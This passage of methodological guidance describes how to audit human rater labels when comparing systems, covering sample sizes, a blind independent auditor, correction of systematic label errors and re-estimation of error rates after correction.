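To compare two systems, a team has to audit each one separately, which takes much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-label rates of 4% and 8%, the auditor would need to recheck about 550 outputs from each system. Most teams can't recheck that many, so their audits will detect only large differences, and they should report the interval for each system.

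The auditor should be someone other than the original raters, who would probably read the rule the same way again. The auditor should receive the sampled outputs in random order, without the system's name or any sign of which group they came from. The auditor labels each one from the text of the rule, with more time than the raters had and with access to sources. The auditor sees the earlier labels only afterwards, because they could sway the verdict, and then explains any difference. A second auditor should repeat part of the sample, since the audit's labels are also human judgements.

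The team should identify the cause of each difference. If a rater overlooked something, the team needs only the estimated error rate. If the auditor finds a pattern, such as clarification requests marked as wrong, the team should search all outputs from every system for it and relabel the matches. Correcting only the sampled cases would fix about 9 of the 68 expected mistakes among the passes. If the rule is unclear, the team has to decide what it should mean, disclose that it has done so, and apply the decision to every system.

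After a large correction, the error rate from the first sample no longer applies to the labels, because the team has fixed the mistakes that sample revealed. A second random sample, drawn from outputs the auditor has not seen, can be used to estimate the error rate of the corrected set. The team should publish this estimate with both versions of the labels and the agreement statistic from before any correction.
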